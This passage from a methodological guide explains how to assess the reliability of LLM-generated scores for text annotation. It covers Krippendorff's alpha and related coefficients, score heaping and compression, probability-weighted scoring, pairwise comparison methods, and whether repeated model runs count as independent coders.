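| Alpha, interval | 0.66 | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Lin's concordance | 0.65 | Lowers it | Lowers it |

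A Bland–Altman plot shows where on the scale the coders disagree, which none of these numbers does. It plots the difference between the two scores for each text against their average, with lines marking the mean difference and the range expected to contain about 95% of differences. For A and B, the mean difference is -0.30 and the range is -0.92 to 0.32. The plot would also show the gap narrowing as the news improves, from -0.7 for the article with the worst news to 0.1 for the one with the best. B applied a consistent rule that was too lenient on bad news, but a researcher who saw only the alpha of 0.66 might suspect careless coding.

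### The thresholds of 0.800 and 0.667

Content analysts customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data with a lower alpha. The alpha for coders A and B is 0.656, slightly below the cutoff for tentative conclusions.

The higher figure goes back to the 1980 edition of Krippendorff's textbook, where he observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables in the field tended to be statistically insignificant when coding reliability was below 0.8. Significance also depends on the number of texts and the strength of the relationship, so the observation can't hold for every study. With equally reliable coding, an analysis of 8,000 articles may detect a relationship that an analysis of 80 central-bank statements would miss.

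Other fields use different cutoffs. Hughes labels an alpha between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", which would include A and B. Their ICC of 0.70 counts as moderate under the bands used in *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, but as good under those in *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of surgeons' fracture repairs.

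Many researchers still treat the thresholds as fixed. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* labels anything above 0.667 acceptable and anything above 0.800 high, without relating either threshold to how the ratings will be used. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, apply alpha to LLM output and use 0.8 as a reference point rather than a required minimum. This is easier to defend, because an error that is tolerable in a rough overview of news coverage may be unacceptable in an index that guides trading.

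The threshold also has to apply to the data the study actually uses. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for one annotator's grades on a scale from 0 to 4 was only 0.571, but the analysis used the average grade from a panel, and those averages had a reliability of 0.802. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ coders is

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

With an alpha of 0.571, averaging the scores of three coders is enough to reach 0.80. The formula assumes that the coders' errors are independent, which is doubtful when several scores come from language models. The researcher also has to average the same number of scores for every text in the study, not only for those in the reliability test.

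### The dispute over chance

Statisticians disagree about how much agreement to attribute to chance. The dispute began with categories, where the arithmetic is easiest to follow. Kappa, a common coefficient for categories, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Coders agree on a share $P_o$ of the answers, and they would agree on a share $P_e$ by chance alone. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered yes to one yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for that question was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which estimates $P_e$ differently, was 0.846 on the same answers.

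Both figures imply that the annotators agreed about 88% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random 11.8% of the time would agree on 79% of answers (0.118² + 0.882²). Kappa uses that 79% as chance agreement, so the annotators achieved only about 9 of the remaining 21 percentage points. Under AC1, chance agreement is 21% (2 × 0.118 × 0.882), so the same 88% gives a high score.

Critics of kappa call this result a paradox, because coders who nearly always agree get a low coefficient. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that AC1 tends to be more stable when one answer is much more common than the others, and that some researchers now report both coefficients. Defenders of kappa reply that near-universal agreement on a common answer proves little, since an annotator who said no to every text without reading it would also match a colleague about 88% of the time. The critics can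 answer that a low kappa doesn't show that the annotators were guessing either, because there may have been too few yes answers to show whether they could recognise one. Including more texts that deserve a yes would help to settle the matter, whichever coefficient the researcher prefers.

Krippendorff has long favored correcting for chance. In 2002 Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken surveyed how 200 content analyses had reported reliability, and compared five popular measures. Krippendorff replied in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) that their discussion revealed many misconceptions about how such measures behave. He judges a coefficient by what its zero means. Alpha is 0 when coders can't tell the texts apart or assign values drawn at random from the common pool.

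For continuous scores, the argument is about how to calculate expected disagreement. Concordance can also be written as one minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, which for A and B is 1 - 0.17/0.49. Its expected disagreement comes from comparing each of A's scores with each of B's, so it includes the coders' difference in severity as part of what chance would produce. Alpha pools the two coders' scores, on the principle that coders should be interchangeable. In a sample this small, the two methods give almost the same expected disagreement. If a thousand articles followed the same pattern, alpha would fall to 0.62 and concordance would stay at 0.65.

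Hughes shows that interval alpha estimates the oldest form of the ICC, which has no separate term for coder severity. Liljequist and colleagues consider that form invalid and misleading when coders differ in severity, because it then estimates neither consistency nor absolute agreement correctly. A defender of alpha can reply that alpha was never meant to estimate the reliability of a particular set of coders. If the codebook is supposed to produce the same data whoever applies it, any difference between scores counts against the codebook. Both positions are reasonable, and for A and B the choice is between coefficients of 0.66 and 0.70.

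A researcher can also report the mean absolute difference, which is in the units of the scale and involves no correction for chance. For A and B it is 0.34. How large a difference is depends on the spread of the scores. A mean difference of 0.1 is small if the scores range from -1 to 1, but if they all lie between 0.4 and 0.5, it is as large as the whole range, and the scores are useless for telling the texts apart. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting an error measure together with the ICC.

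### How the mix of texts changes alpha

Expected disagreement depends on how much the scores vary, so alpha can change a great deal even when the coders' behavior stays the same. For example, two coders who differ by exactly 0.1 on every article, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, will have a higher alpha on articles whose scores vary widely than on articles whose scores are close together.

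| News | First coder | Second coder | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventful month | -0.8, -0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 | -0.7, -0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.722 | 0.99 |
| Quiet month | -0.1, -0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 | 0, -0.15, 0.1, -0.05, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.55 |

The coders are equally precise in both months, but in the quiet one a disagreement of 0.1 is as large as most of the differences between articles, so the scores are a poor guide to which article is more positive. A lower alpha is appropriate if the study needs to compare those articles with each other, but it doesn't mean the coders became careless. The ICC and concordance fall for the same reason, and *Metric Hub* (2026) warns that a restricted range can make Pearson's correlation misleading too. If every text gets the same score, $D_e$ is zero and alpha is undefined. Santos's uncertainty scale came close to this,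 with all 80 statements scoring 2 or 3.

Easy texts can have the opposite effect. Suppose two coders rate the relevance of five energy articles. One gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the other gives 0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.9. Alpha is 0.37, so they can barely distinguish a fairly relevant article from a highly relevant one. Now add five football reports that both coters score 0. Alpha rises to 0.96, although the coders agree no better about energy news. The higher figure is accurate if the task is to separate energy news from football, but it does not justify a weekly index that gives an article scored 0.9 one and a half times the weight of one scored 0.6.

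The effect depends on where the easy texts fall on the scale. Adding five irrelevant articles with a polarity of 0 to those scored by A and B would lower alpha only from 0.66 to 0.65, because zeros in the middle of the scale reduce observed and expected disagreement by about the same proportion. A researcher can check for both effects by calculating alpha separately for the texts that matter to the study and reporting the spread of scores with it.

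Nulls need a separate test because alpha uses only texts with at least two scores. If one of two coders gives an article a polarity of 0.6 and the other marks it "not applicable", alpha leaves out the article and so does not count the disagreement. The researcher should first measure agreement on the yes-or-no question of whether the scale applies, and then calculate interval alpha for the texts that both coders scored.

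### What happens when scores become categories

Researchers often turn scores into labels such as positive and negative before measuring agreement. A tiny difference across a boundary then counts as full disagreement, while a large difference within the same label counts as none. For example, if the boundary between neutral and positive is 0.1, coders who give an article 0.09 and 0.11 disagree, but coders who give it -0.9 and -0.2 agree that it is negative.

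The choice of boundary can determine the result. Nominal alpha, the version for unordered categories, treats any mismatch as a disagreement of 1. If A and B's scores are divided into "below 0" and "0 or above", the coders agree on four of the five articles and nominal alpha is 0.57. The article with the largest gap, -0.8 against -0.1, counts as agreement. With a boundary at 0.4, they agree on all five and nominal alpha is 1.00. A researcher who chooses the boundary after seeing the scores could pick one that inflates alpha.

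Krippendorff's worked example shows how much information is lost when ratings are treated as unordered categories. Four observers rated 12 items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as nominal, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as interval data, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring values. Barrie and colleagues therefore use squared differences for ratings of political ideology from 1 to 10, and nominal alpha only for true categories. Alpha is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which version was used.

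### Choosing the test texts

An agreement coefficient measures agreement on the texts in the test, so those texts should be a random sample of the ones the study will score. Choosing clear examples would overstate how well the coders agree, and choosing difficult ones would probably understate it. The test should also exclude any texts used to write or revise the codebook, because the researcher may have adjusted the rules to fit them.

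A simple random sample can contain very few texts of an important kind. If only 2% of articles express strong uncertainty, a sample of 100 would contain about two. The researcher can take extra texts from such a group, but should then report its results separately or weight the texts to match their share of the collection. Otherwise the added variety will raise alpha, as explained above.

The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish good agreement from poor. *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition* gives an approximate confidence interval for Lin's concordance. It transforms the coefficient to

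$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho_c}{1-\rho_c}$$

For two coders with the same average and spread, the standard error of $z$ simplifies to $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of texts. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives the following 95% intervals for an estimate of 0.80.

| Texts scored by both coders | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
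| 200 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

With 50 texts and an estimate of 0.80, the true agreement could plausibly lie almost anywhere between Krippendorff's lower threshold and excellent agreement. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, but LLM scores often aren't, so it is better suited to planning a test than to reporting the results.

Most researchers use a bootstrap to calculate the interval they report around alpha. In the version Hughes recommends, software draws texts at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. Each text keeps all of its scores. The software then recalculates alpha from the new observed disagreement and the original expected disagreement. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting alphas form the interval. For Krippendorff's 12 items, with the scores treated as categories,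 Hughes obtained an alpha of 0.74 and an interval of 0.46 to 1.00. Leaving out the one item on which all four observers disagreed raised alpha to 0.86.

The accuracy of a confidence interval depends on how the bootstrap is done. In Hughes's simulations, 95% intervals from a bootstrap method that Krippendorff had recommended contained the true value only 74% of the time. Barrie and colleagues resample individual scores instead of whole texts, so a resample can contain some of a text's scores without the others. Resampling texts is safer because the main uncertainty is usually about which texts are in the sample. If many of them are reprints of the same agency story, the software should draw each group of reprints together, since ten copies provide little more information about the coders than one.

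### Matching the coefficient to the use

The choice of coefficient depends on which errors would change the study's conclusions.

| Use of the scores | What coders must agree on | Suitable measure | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking texts | Order | Rank correlation | 1.00 |
| Ranking texts when the gaps between them matter | Differences between texts | ICC, consistency | 0.80 |
| Comparing levels | The scores themselves | ICC (absolute agreement), concordance or interval alpha, plus the mean difference | 0.70, 0.65 or 0.66; mean difference -0.30 |
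| Applying a cutoff | Which side of the cutoff a text falls on | Nominal alpha at that cutoff | 0.57 at 0; 1.00 at 0.4 |

A researcher who wants the 50 most negative articles for closer reading could use either A or B, because both put the articles in the same order. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same point about choosing the most and least attractive faces from average ratings. Severity is also harmless in many forecasts, as long as one coder scores all the texts, because the forecasting method can adjust for a constant shift.

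Differences in level between coders matter whenever a comparison uses scores from more than one of them. If A scored January's articles and B scored February's, average polarity would rise by 0.3 even if the news had not changed. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends ICC(A,1) for two fixed raters who score every item on a continuous scale, and interval alpha for three or more LLM judges. Either would reveal this difference in level, and alpha is better when some scores are missing.

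Coders can have high absolute agreement on a scale and still disagree about which articles pass a cutoff. The oil-news study used a relevance cutoff of 0.1 to decide which articles received a polarity score. If two coders rated an article's relevance at 0.08 and 0.12, the difference would add almost nothing to the observed disagreement in interval alpha, but only one of them would go on to score its polarity. A researcher who uses such a cutoff therefore needs to test whether coders place articles on the same side of it, using a sample with enough articles close to the cutoff.

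## Whether the numbers form an even scale

Interval alpha and weekly averages both assume an even scale, on which equal gaps between numbers mean equal differences in the construct. For example, a rise in polarity from 0 to 0.3 has to represent as much added optimism as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9. A scale whose numbers show only the order is called ordinal.

Uneven steps between scores can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose a model returns only 0, 0.3 or 0.7. One week it gives two articles 0.3 each, and the next week it gives one article 0 and another 0.7, so the average rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If the articles scored 0.3 really belong at 0.4, the average instead falls from 0.40 to 0.35, even though the order of the three values hasn't changed.

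### Heaping and compression

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) distinguishes two common ways that LLM scores depart from an even scale. Heaping means that scores bunch on a few values, and compression means that few scores fall at the ends of the scale.

The probabilities that a model gives to the possible scores can explain heaping. For a mildly positive article, they might be 0.30 for "0.2", 0.50 for "0.3" and 0.20 for "0.4". For a slightly more positive article, they might be 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40. At a low temperature, the software returns 0.3 for both articles, so the scores don't reflect the difference in the model's probabilities.

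Models may also favor numbers that appear often in their training text. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that one large collection of training text contains "25 percent" about 5 million times, but "24 percent" or "26 percent" only about 1 million times. They think that biases of this kind probably cause heaping. If so, a number that is common in training text will be assigned to a wider range of articles than a rare one, and the steps between scores will be uneven.

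*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tested for these biases by asking five models for random numbers. Qwen and Mistral models tended to return 1, while Gemma tended to return the lowest and highest numbers. The pattern changed considerably when the prompt also described a scoring task, so a researcher can't measure a model's bias towards certain numbers once and apply the same correction everywhere.

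A scale with more points doesn't necessarily produce finer scores. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of the answers. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20. (This is a different Dai from the oil-news study.)

On scales with unusual ranges, a model's tendency to give round numbers can strongly affect its scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5-mini graded the same 2,284 answers on several scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 79% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave 59% of the time. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the first score is 100 and the second is 80, so many answers lost 20 points because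 the maximum wasn't a round number. Telling the model to give the maximum to any excellent answer reduced the share of mathematics answers whose converted score differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale from 65% to 3%. For open-ended questions, the share only fell from 97% to 72%.

The cause of compression is less obvious, and scores can crowd towards different parts of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which scores crowded towards the middle. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which had models rate the quality of chatbot answers, scores crowded into a narrow band near the top and produced frequent ties. A scale stays even if compression shrinks every gap by the same factor, as with coder B in the earlier example, who used half as wide a range as coder A but kept all the steps the same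 size. The scale becomes uneven when only the ends are compressed, so that 0.9 covers both strongly and extremely positive articles.

### The oil-news scores

Dai and colleagues published summary statistics for the polarity scores of the 8,639 articles in their sample.

| Source of the score | Lowest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -0.90 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
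| Llama 3.2-3b | -1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| FinBERT | -0.98 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Alpha Vantage | -0.91 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's quartiles are exactly 0, 0.3 and 0.7. This suggests that the model scored mostly in tenths, but it doesn't prove that the scores heap on certain values, because any set of scores in tenths would have quartiles in tenths. Counting how often each value occurs would show whether they do. There is direct evidence of heaping for Llama, since about 42% of its scores are exactly zero. Some of these zeros may be converted nulls or neutral articles. But GPT-4o scored the same set of articles and rated at least half of them positive, so Llama's zeros probably include many mildly positive articles.

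FinBERT's scores also cluster, in this case near the top of the scale. They are calculated from its class probabilities, which tend towards the extremes, so uneven distributions aren't unique to LLMs.

GPT-4o's scores never fell below -0.9 or rose above 0.9. This looks like compression, because the sample covers March 2020, when crude futures lost about a quarter of their value in one week, and some of that month's articles presumably deserved -1.0. The prompt may have contributed, since its only example had a polarity of -0.9. Llama received the same prompt and returned -1.0 at least once, so the example did not prevent every model from giving the lowest score.

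### Reference scores from human choices

To find out whether the steps of a scale are even, a researcher needs a second measurement whose spacing has a known meaning. Licht and colleagues used human choices between pairs of texts. Their three datasets came from political science:

| Texts | Construct | Number of texts | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers about immigration | Fear or worry expressed | 334 | 6,489 |
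| Television advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections | Negativity towards the candidates mentioned | 935 | 9,489 |
| Statements in US House committee hearings | Grandstanding, as opposed to seeking facts | 3,499 | 38,348 |

The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. If texts $i$ and $j$ have scores $z_i$ and $z_j$, the probability that a coder picks $i$ as the more negative is

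$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose coders pick advertisement A over B in three of four comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so the formula puts A above B by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If they also pick B over C in three of four comparisons, B is 1.10 above C. A is then 2.20 above C, which implies odds of 9 to 1, so coders should pick A over C in 90% of comparisons. Software finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

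A gap of 1.10 means odds of 3 to 1 anywhere on this scale, so equal gaps always mean equal odds. Researchers must further assume that equal odds correspond to equal differences in negativity. The scale also has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Pairwise scores can therefore show that one article is more positive than another, but can't show that either is positive unless the researcher includes texts known to be neutral.

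### Weighting a score by its probabilities

Licht and colleagues asked two Llama and three Qwen models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, to rate single texts from 1 to 9. The models often agreed only modestly, even within the same family, and the distributions of their ratings looked different from each other and from that of the reference scores. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8.

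A researcher can recover some of the lost detail by using the probabilities of all nine scores instead of only the score returned. If $P_i(k)$ is the probability that the model answers $k$ for text $i$, the weighted score is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P_i(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P_i(k)}$$

The denominator corrects for any probability on tokens that aren't scores. For one advertisement, a model might put 0.5 on 6, 0.3 on 7, 0.1 on 8 and the remaining 0.1 on other tokens. Its weighted score is (3.0 + 2.1 + 0.8) / 0.9, or 6.56. For a second advertisement it might put 0.3 on 5 and 0.6 on 6, which gives 5.1 / 0.9, or 5.67. The most likely score is 6 for both. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, that taking the most likely score reduces different distributions to the same number and discards their shape.

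The scale of 1 to 9 was a practical choice, because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. A polarity of -0.35 may take several tokens, and the formula would then need the probability of each complete string. Asking for a single digit and converting it afterwards is simpler.

Weighting ratings by their probabilities changes little when the model is nearly certain. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.99 and 7 a probability of 0.01, the weighted score is 6.01, so scores that cluster at 6 stay clustered there. Weighting can also compress the scores somewhat, because any doubt about a text at the top of the scale lowers its score. A text with a probability of 0.8 on 9 and 0.2 on 8 scores 8.8.

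### Good order, uneven distances

Licht and colleagues compared weighted scores with pairwise prompting, in which the model chooses between two texts and the Bradley–Terry formula converts its choices into scores. The order of the texts can affect the model's choice, so they presented each pair in four versions, reversing the order and swapping the labels. In one example, the probabilities of choosing the same text were 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651, and they used the average, 0.688.

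They judged each method on 100 held-out texts per dataset, using rank correlation for the order and root mean squared error for the distances. The error is on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.20 is a fifth of the scale. The results below are for Qwen-2.5-72B with five scored examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Rank correlation, pairwise | Rank correlation, weighted | Error, pairwise | Error, weighted |
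|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fear | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Advertisement negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that weighted scoring of single texts is at least as good as pairwise prompting and requires much less computation. Comparing every pair of the 8,639 oil articles would take about 37 million comparisons, though a sample of pairs would be enough. Their conclusion holds for the order of the texts, but on two of the three datasets pairwise prompting produced distances between texts that were closer to those in the reference scores. The same gap appears with the smaller Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison may favor pairwise prompting somewhat, because its scores come from the same formula as the reference scores.

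Two models can rank texts almost equally well and still differ in how far apart they place them. On the advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B reached a rank correlation of 0.90, close to Qwen's 0.92, but its error was 0.25, compared with Qwen's 0.17. Llama's probabilities were so concentrated on single answers that weighting barely spread the scores out, and they stayed bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1.0 after conversion. Licht and colleagues advise choosing a model according to the use, so Llama would be adequate for ranking advertisements, but Qwen would be better for measuring how far apart they are.

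Some of the measured error comes from the human reference scores. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen and the reference scores had ranked in opposite orders, and showed them to four annotators who didn't know which ranking came from which source. By majority vote, the annotators sided with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the reference on one. The other 18 had no clear winner. Two of the four annotators had co-written the study, and agreement among the four was low, but the result is lopsided enough to suggest that the reference scores contained mistakes.

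Researchers who have human comparisons can also use them to fine-tune a small model. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than the models they prompted, to score the text people chose in each pair above the other. With 1,000 pairs, its rank correlations were 0.83 for immigration fear, 0.88 for advertisements and 0.70 for grandstanding. With 2,000 they were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted models. Its errors were still larger than the lowest errors from prompting, most clearly for advertisements (0.19 against 0.13). But a model trained this way computes its score directly instead of writing it out in tokens, so a tendency to write round numbers can't cause heaping.

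### Newer models

Models released since then still return uneven scores. If two scales are even and their ends mean the same thing, a text should fall at the same relative position on both. Jo and colleagues tested this on five models from 2026. For toxicity, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third of continuous scales centred on 0, such as -5 to 5, but only 12% to 22% in the top third of continuous scales without negative numbers. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" wherever it appeared, which left little use for the lower half of the centred scales. For political leaning and sentiment, the scores also clustered at midpoints and whole numbers.

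Letting the models reason for longer hardly helped. Across the three models that Jo and colleagues tested at several levels of reasoning, the average shift caused by a change of scale fell by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Stronger models tend to score more steadily. Kim and colleagues compared scores on a range of 0 to 5 with scores on a range of 0.74 to 1.48. After conversion to a common scale, the two differed by more than 10 points out of 100 for 13% of answers with GPT-5.4, 39% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 99% with Llama-3.1-8B. But the smallest of three Qwen3 models was steadier than the larger two. Rewriting the scale can also change the order of the scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to the levels of a rubric, so that the best level had the lowest number, and then converted the scores back. This affected every model tested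 to some degree.

Weighting still helps when the probabilities are available. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually beat the single score the model returned, although the best range for the scale varied between models and datasets. But researchers often can't get the probabilities. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic has never provided them for its Claude models, and that Google stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI provided them for the 20 most likely tokens with GPT-4o, but for only five with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and not in every configuration. Five tokens can't cover every score on a scale from 1 to 9, though the missing scores are the least likely and usually matter little.

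A reasoning model's answer depends on the chain of reasoning it generates first, so the probabilities that follow directly from the prompt may not match the actual spread of answers (*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, 2026). Measuring them after the reasoning may not help, because by then the text often points to one answer. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and then a yes-or-no verdict in JSON, a structured format that the oil-news prompt also required. At least 99.4% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999. A nine-point scale might leave more doubt than a yes-or-no verdict, but if the probabilities were that concentrated, weighting the answers by them would barely change the score.

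One substitute is to run the same prompt several times and average the results. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten runs at a temperature of 1 for models that don't provide their probabilities. If six runs return 0.3 and four return 0.4, the average is 0.34. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and averaging doesn't change the result for a text that gets the same score every time.

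Hsiao proposes asking the model for a yes-or-no judgement and its confidence from 0 to 100, after warning it that it tends to be overconfident and having it argue both sides. In a test on summaries of news articles, agreement between this confidence and human ratings improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while agreement between weighted scores and human ratings rose and fell. The method suits constructs that can be read as a probability, such as whether an article is about oil, but not polarity, which is a matter of degree.

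### What each kind of scale permits

| Claim | What the scores must get right | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Article A is more positive than article B | Order | Heaping produces ties |
| A and B are further apart than C and D | Spacing | Some steps are wider than others |
| Average polarity rose this week | Spacing, unless the rise shows at every cutoff | A different mix of articles changes the result |
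| More articles passed the cutoff this week | Order, and a cutoff with a fixed meaning | The cutoff falls on a heap |

There is good evidence that the scores put texts in the right order, at least for sentiment. On all 16 scales that Jo and colleagues tried, the rank correlation between the models' scores and human ratings of film reviews was between 0.87 and 0.95. For toxicity it was only 0.24 to 0.38, perhaps because the human figure was the share of people who called a comment toxic rather than a rating of how toxic it was.

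Cutoffs don't require evenly spaced scores, but when many articles share the same score, a small change in the cutoff can change the count a lot. Llama gave 42% of the oil articles a polarity of exactly 0, so changing the cutoff from "above 0" to "0 or above" adds 42% of the sample to the count. A cutoff between two common scores is safer than one on a common score.

Averages are the most contested case. Researchers in many fields average ordinal ratings, such as answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and argue that this rarely changes their conclusions. Jo and colleagues regard these ratings as ordinal because the points may not be equally far apart, but they acknowledge that others often treat them as interval data.

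The defence works when the share of articles above each cutoff moves in the same direction. Suppose the possible scores are again 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Last week 30% of articles scored above 0 and 10% scored above 0.3, and this week the figures are 40% and 20%. The average has risen, and it would have risen with any three values in the same order. In the two-article example at the start of this section, the share above 0 fell while the share above 0.3 rose, so whether the average rose or fell depended on the spacing. Even when the spacing can't change the direction, it affects the size of the change, so a researcher couldn't say that optimism rose twice as much this month as last.

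Averaging is also fairly safe when a model only rounds its scores. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves a score by at most 0.05, and over the 28 articles in an average week of the oil sample, most of these errors would cancel out. They don't cancel out if they are all in the same direction. If Llama scores mildly positive articles as 0, and these outnumber mildly negative ones, its weekly averages will be too low, by an amount that varies with the week's news.

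The spacing of the article scores can still affect the forecasts, because each weekly polarity figure is an average of those scores, and their spacing can change which week comes out higher. Stretching or squeezing the weekly figures themselves would make little difference as long as their order stayed the same, because LightGBM makes predictions by splitting each feature at cutoffs.

A researcher can test how much the spacing between scores matters by changing the most common scores to other plausible values, for example from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, and recalculating the index each time. If the forecasts or regression results change noticeably, they depend on unverified spacing.

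## Whether runs, prompts and models count as independent coders

The agreement between coders A and B was informative because each had scored the articles alone. A researcher who uses an LLM has one set of scores and must choose a source for a second. The easiest option is to run the same prompt again, but the researcher could also paraphrase the prompt, use another company's model or hire a person. Software can calculate an alpha for any of these comparisons, but each alpha is evidence of something different.

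### Why coders have to work independently

Agreement between coders is evidence about the text only when other explanations for it are unlikely. Suppose one analyst assigns a polarity of -0.6 to a report of a refinery fire and a colleague copies the number. The scores agree perfectly, but the second adds no information. If the colleague had scored the report independently and also arrived at -0.6, the most likely explanation would be that the report deserves roughly that score under the codebook.

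Krippendorff's conditions rule out copying and discussion. Separate calls to a model meet them easily because one call has no memory of another, as Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*. When a model gives several opinions in a single reply, it generates the later ones from text that already contains the earlier ones, so the process resembles a discussion more than separate codings. In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) tried a prompt of this kind, in which GPT-4o played two graders and then a third who made the final decision.

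Coders who never communicate can still make the same mistake. Two analysts trained at the same bank might both misread news of output cuts. To see what this does to agreement, write coder $j$'s score for text $i$ as

$$x_{ij} = \tau_i + s_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the correct score, $s_i$ is an error that every coder makes on that text, and $e_{ij}$ is the coder's own error. Suppose the three are unrelated and have variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The correlation between two coders is then (0.5 + 0.3) / 1.0, or 0.80, because the shared error moves both coders' scores in the same direction, just as the content of the text does. Each coder's correlation with the correct scores is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71. If none of the error were shared, each coder would be exactly as accurate as before, but the two would correlate at only 0.50.

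Averaging the scores of more coders reduces only the errors they don't share. With ten coders, the average has a reliability of 0.98 but correlates with the correct scores at only 0.78, and adding more coders could not raise that correlation above 0.79. The researcher can't tell from the coders' scores alone how much of their agreement is shared error, and so needs another coder who is likely to make different mistakes.

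### Four possible second coders

| Second coder | What stays the same | What agreement can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another run | Model and prompt | Stability | Any mistake the model makes consistently |
| A paraphrased prompt | Model and definition | That the scores don't depend on one wording | Mistakes the model makes under every wording |
| Another model | Prompt | Reproducibility across models | Mistakes that models share |
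| A person | Codebook | Reproducibility across models and people, or accuracy if the person's scores are an accepted standard | Mistakes that models and people share |

Paraphrasing the prompt is best understood as a test of whether the scores depend on the definition of the construct or on incidental wording. It doesn't fit neatly into Krippendorff's three kinds of reliability, because the model stays the same while the instructions change.

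Comparing a model with a person doesn't necessarily test accuracy. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that human reference labels are imperfect, so a model may agree with them more without being closer to the truth. One person's scores are only a second coder's scores until there is a reason to treat them as a standard. The person also has to score the texts without seeing the model's scores.

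### Repeated runs and low temperature

Two runs close together differ mainly because the software chooses tokens at random, and a low temperature makes that choice less random. Suppose that for one article, at a temperature of 1, a model gives "0.3" a probability of 0.6 and "0.4" a probability of 0.4. If each score is a single token, the temperature formula gives the following results.

| Temperature | Probability of 0.3 | Probability of 0.4 | Chance that two runs match |
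|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 79% |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

The article, the prompt and the model are the same in every row, so the higher agreement adds no evidence that 0.3 is correct. If the correct score is 0.4, the runs at the lowest temperature agree perfectly on the wrong score. A low temperature still makes a study easier to repeat, but the researcher shouldn't present the resulting alpha as support for the scores.

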